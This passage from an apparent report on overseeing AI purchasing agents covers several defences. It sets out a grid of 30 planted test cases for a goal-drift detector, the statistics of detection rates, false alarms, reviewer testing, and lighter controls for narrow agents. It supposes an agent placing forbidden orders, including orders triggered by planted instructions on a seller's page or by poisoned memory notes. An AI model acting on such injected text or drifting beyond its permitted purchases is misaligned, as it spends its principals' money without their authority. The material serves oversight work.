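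### What 30 planted cases can establish

A company can test a detector by planting drift and measuring how much of it the detector catches. IMDA describes a similar test of data access at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The consultancy Knovel Engineering set up a grid of seven user accounts and four areas of data. Its testers logged in to restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts weren't permitted to access. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

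A grid works for the purchasing agent too. The company could take five kinds of forbidden order (food, gifts, gift cards, furniture and a split order) and six ways in which each might come about:

- An employee asks for it.
- The agent misreads an acceptable request.
- A seller's page contains planted instructions.
- The agent places the order overnight.
- A note in the agent's memory encourages it.
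- The software drops a rule when it shortens the conversation.

That gives 30 cases. The company should run them on a copy of the agent connected to fake seller accounts, so that the tests don't order real gift cards. If the agent refuses to place a forbidden order, the testers will have to script the order or edit a recorded trace to give the detector something to detect. Edited traces may be easier to detect than real drift. The people who tuned the detector should not run the tests.

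Suppose the detector catches all 30. If its true detection rate is *d* and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect result is *d*³⁰. A detector that catches 95% of such drift would get a perfect result 21% of the time, and one that catches 90% would do so about 4% of the time. The lowest rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which

*d*³⁰ = 0.05, so *d* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

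A perfect result therefore supports a detection rate of about 90% or more, not 100%. One miss lowers the figure to about 85%. Stronger claims need many more cases:

| Detection rate to support | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The test supports a much lower detection rate for any one kind of drift. Only six of the 30 cases involve gift cards, and catching all six supports a rate of only about 61% for that kind. The cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. A detector that recognises one gift-card order will probably recognise the others, and thirty rewordings of a single request would provide little more evidence than one case.

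The result also applies only to drift like the planted cases. A detector that catches every gift-card case may still miss an agent that starts to favour one seller, and adding more gift-card cases won't reveal this. Gradual drift needs a separate test. The company takes a copy of its accepted records, removes a few more escalations from each month than from the month before, and measures how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. Each sequence of months counts as one case, however many orders it contains.

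A detector that flags every order would also catch all 30 cases, so the company also has to run it on accepted orders and count the false alarms. The people who receive the alarms need testing too. If the detector catches 90% of forbidden orders and the manager responds correctly to 90% of those alarms, the company stops only 81% of forbidden orders. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they decide. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Planting a few test orders in the manager's queue would help show which.

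### Monitoring in place of a written purpose

Some companies may buy monitoring to avoid deciding what an agent is for. Managers can show a dashboard after a few weeks, but to write down the agent's purpose, procurement, finance and human resources have to agree on details such as what counts as a business expense. Balasubramanian argues in her ISACA piece that the questions a team can and can't answer about its controls reveal more about readiness than "any dashboard metric".

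Some products make it easier to skip defining what an agent should do. Proofpoint describes a mode that observes an agent for a while, then proposes a manifest based on the tools, data and models it used. A security team reviews the proposal before the software enforces it. If an agent meant to buy office supplies had been ordering cakes for months, the manifest would reflect those orders whether or not they were appropriate, just as an unreviewed baseline would. The security team is poorly placed to correct this because it doesn't decide what counts as office supplies.

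However, people often discover a rule only when somebody breaks it. For example, few managers would think to prohibit birthday cake orders until an agent had placed one. Observation can also reveal a data source that the engineers forgot to list. Some monitoring is useful even without a written purpose, such as an alert for repeated failed sign-ins or a trace that helps with an investigation.

The objection is strongest against tools sold to detect goal drift, because tests of the Intent Profile suggest that these tools need a clear statement of the goal. A company can reasonably use observed behaviour as a first draft of that statement, provided that the person responsible for the agent's purpose accepts or strikes out each line. For the purchasing agent, that person is the procurement manager, who should see examples of the goods it bought as well as the tools it used.

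### When a narrow agent needs less

An agent doesn't need all seven steps if ordinary code enforces its limits, its mistakes are minor and reversible, and it handles no sensitive data. Several companies in IMDA's framework already vary their controls this way. The drug company MSD gives agents with little autonomy a lightweight review and reviews the technical design of the most autonomous ones.

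Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of these biweekly. An engineer must approve the agent's work on another 30%. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

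Access requests are a doubtful choice for the lowest tier. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what someone read or copied in the meantime. A company that sorts actions by reversibility should ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

The purchasing agent could qualify for lighter treatment if the company replaced "office supplies" with a list of 200 product codes and had the ordering system reject everything else. The agent then couldn't buy cake or gift cards, even if its prompt or model changed. It might still order too much toner, but the $2,000 monthly limit would cap the cost, and the company could return unopened boxes.

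This version of the agent would need an entry in the inventory, an owner, an off switch that works, and a test to confirm that the ordering system rejects forbidden orders. Someone should also read the monthly bill. The agent could do without a baseline or a drift detector, because these might cost more than the drift itself. For example, 90 minutes spent on false alarms at $40 an hour would cost as much as a $60 cake.

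A company can also start with a narrow agent and add controls before widening its access. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave two coding assistants only to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems. It blocked connections to outside tool servers and built central logging during that phase, and is now extending the assistants to other agencies. The purchasing agent would need the full assessment if the company let it read supplier contracts or negotiate by email, because the $2,000 limit would not cap losses from a leaked contract or a promise it made to a seller.
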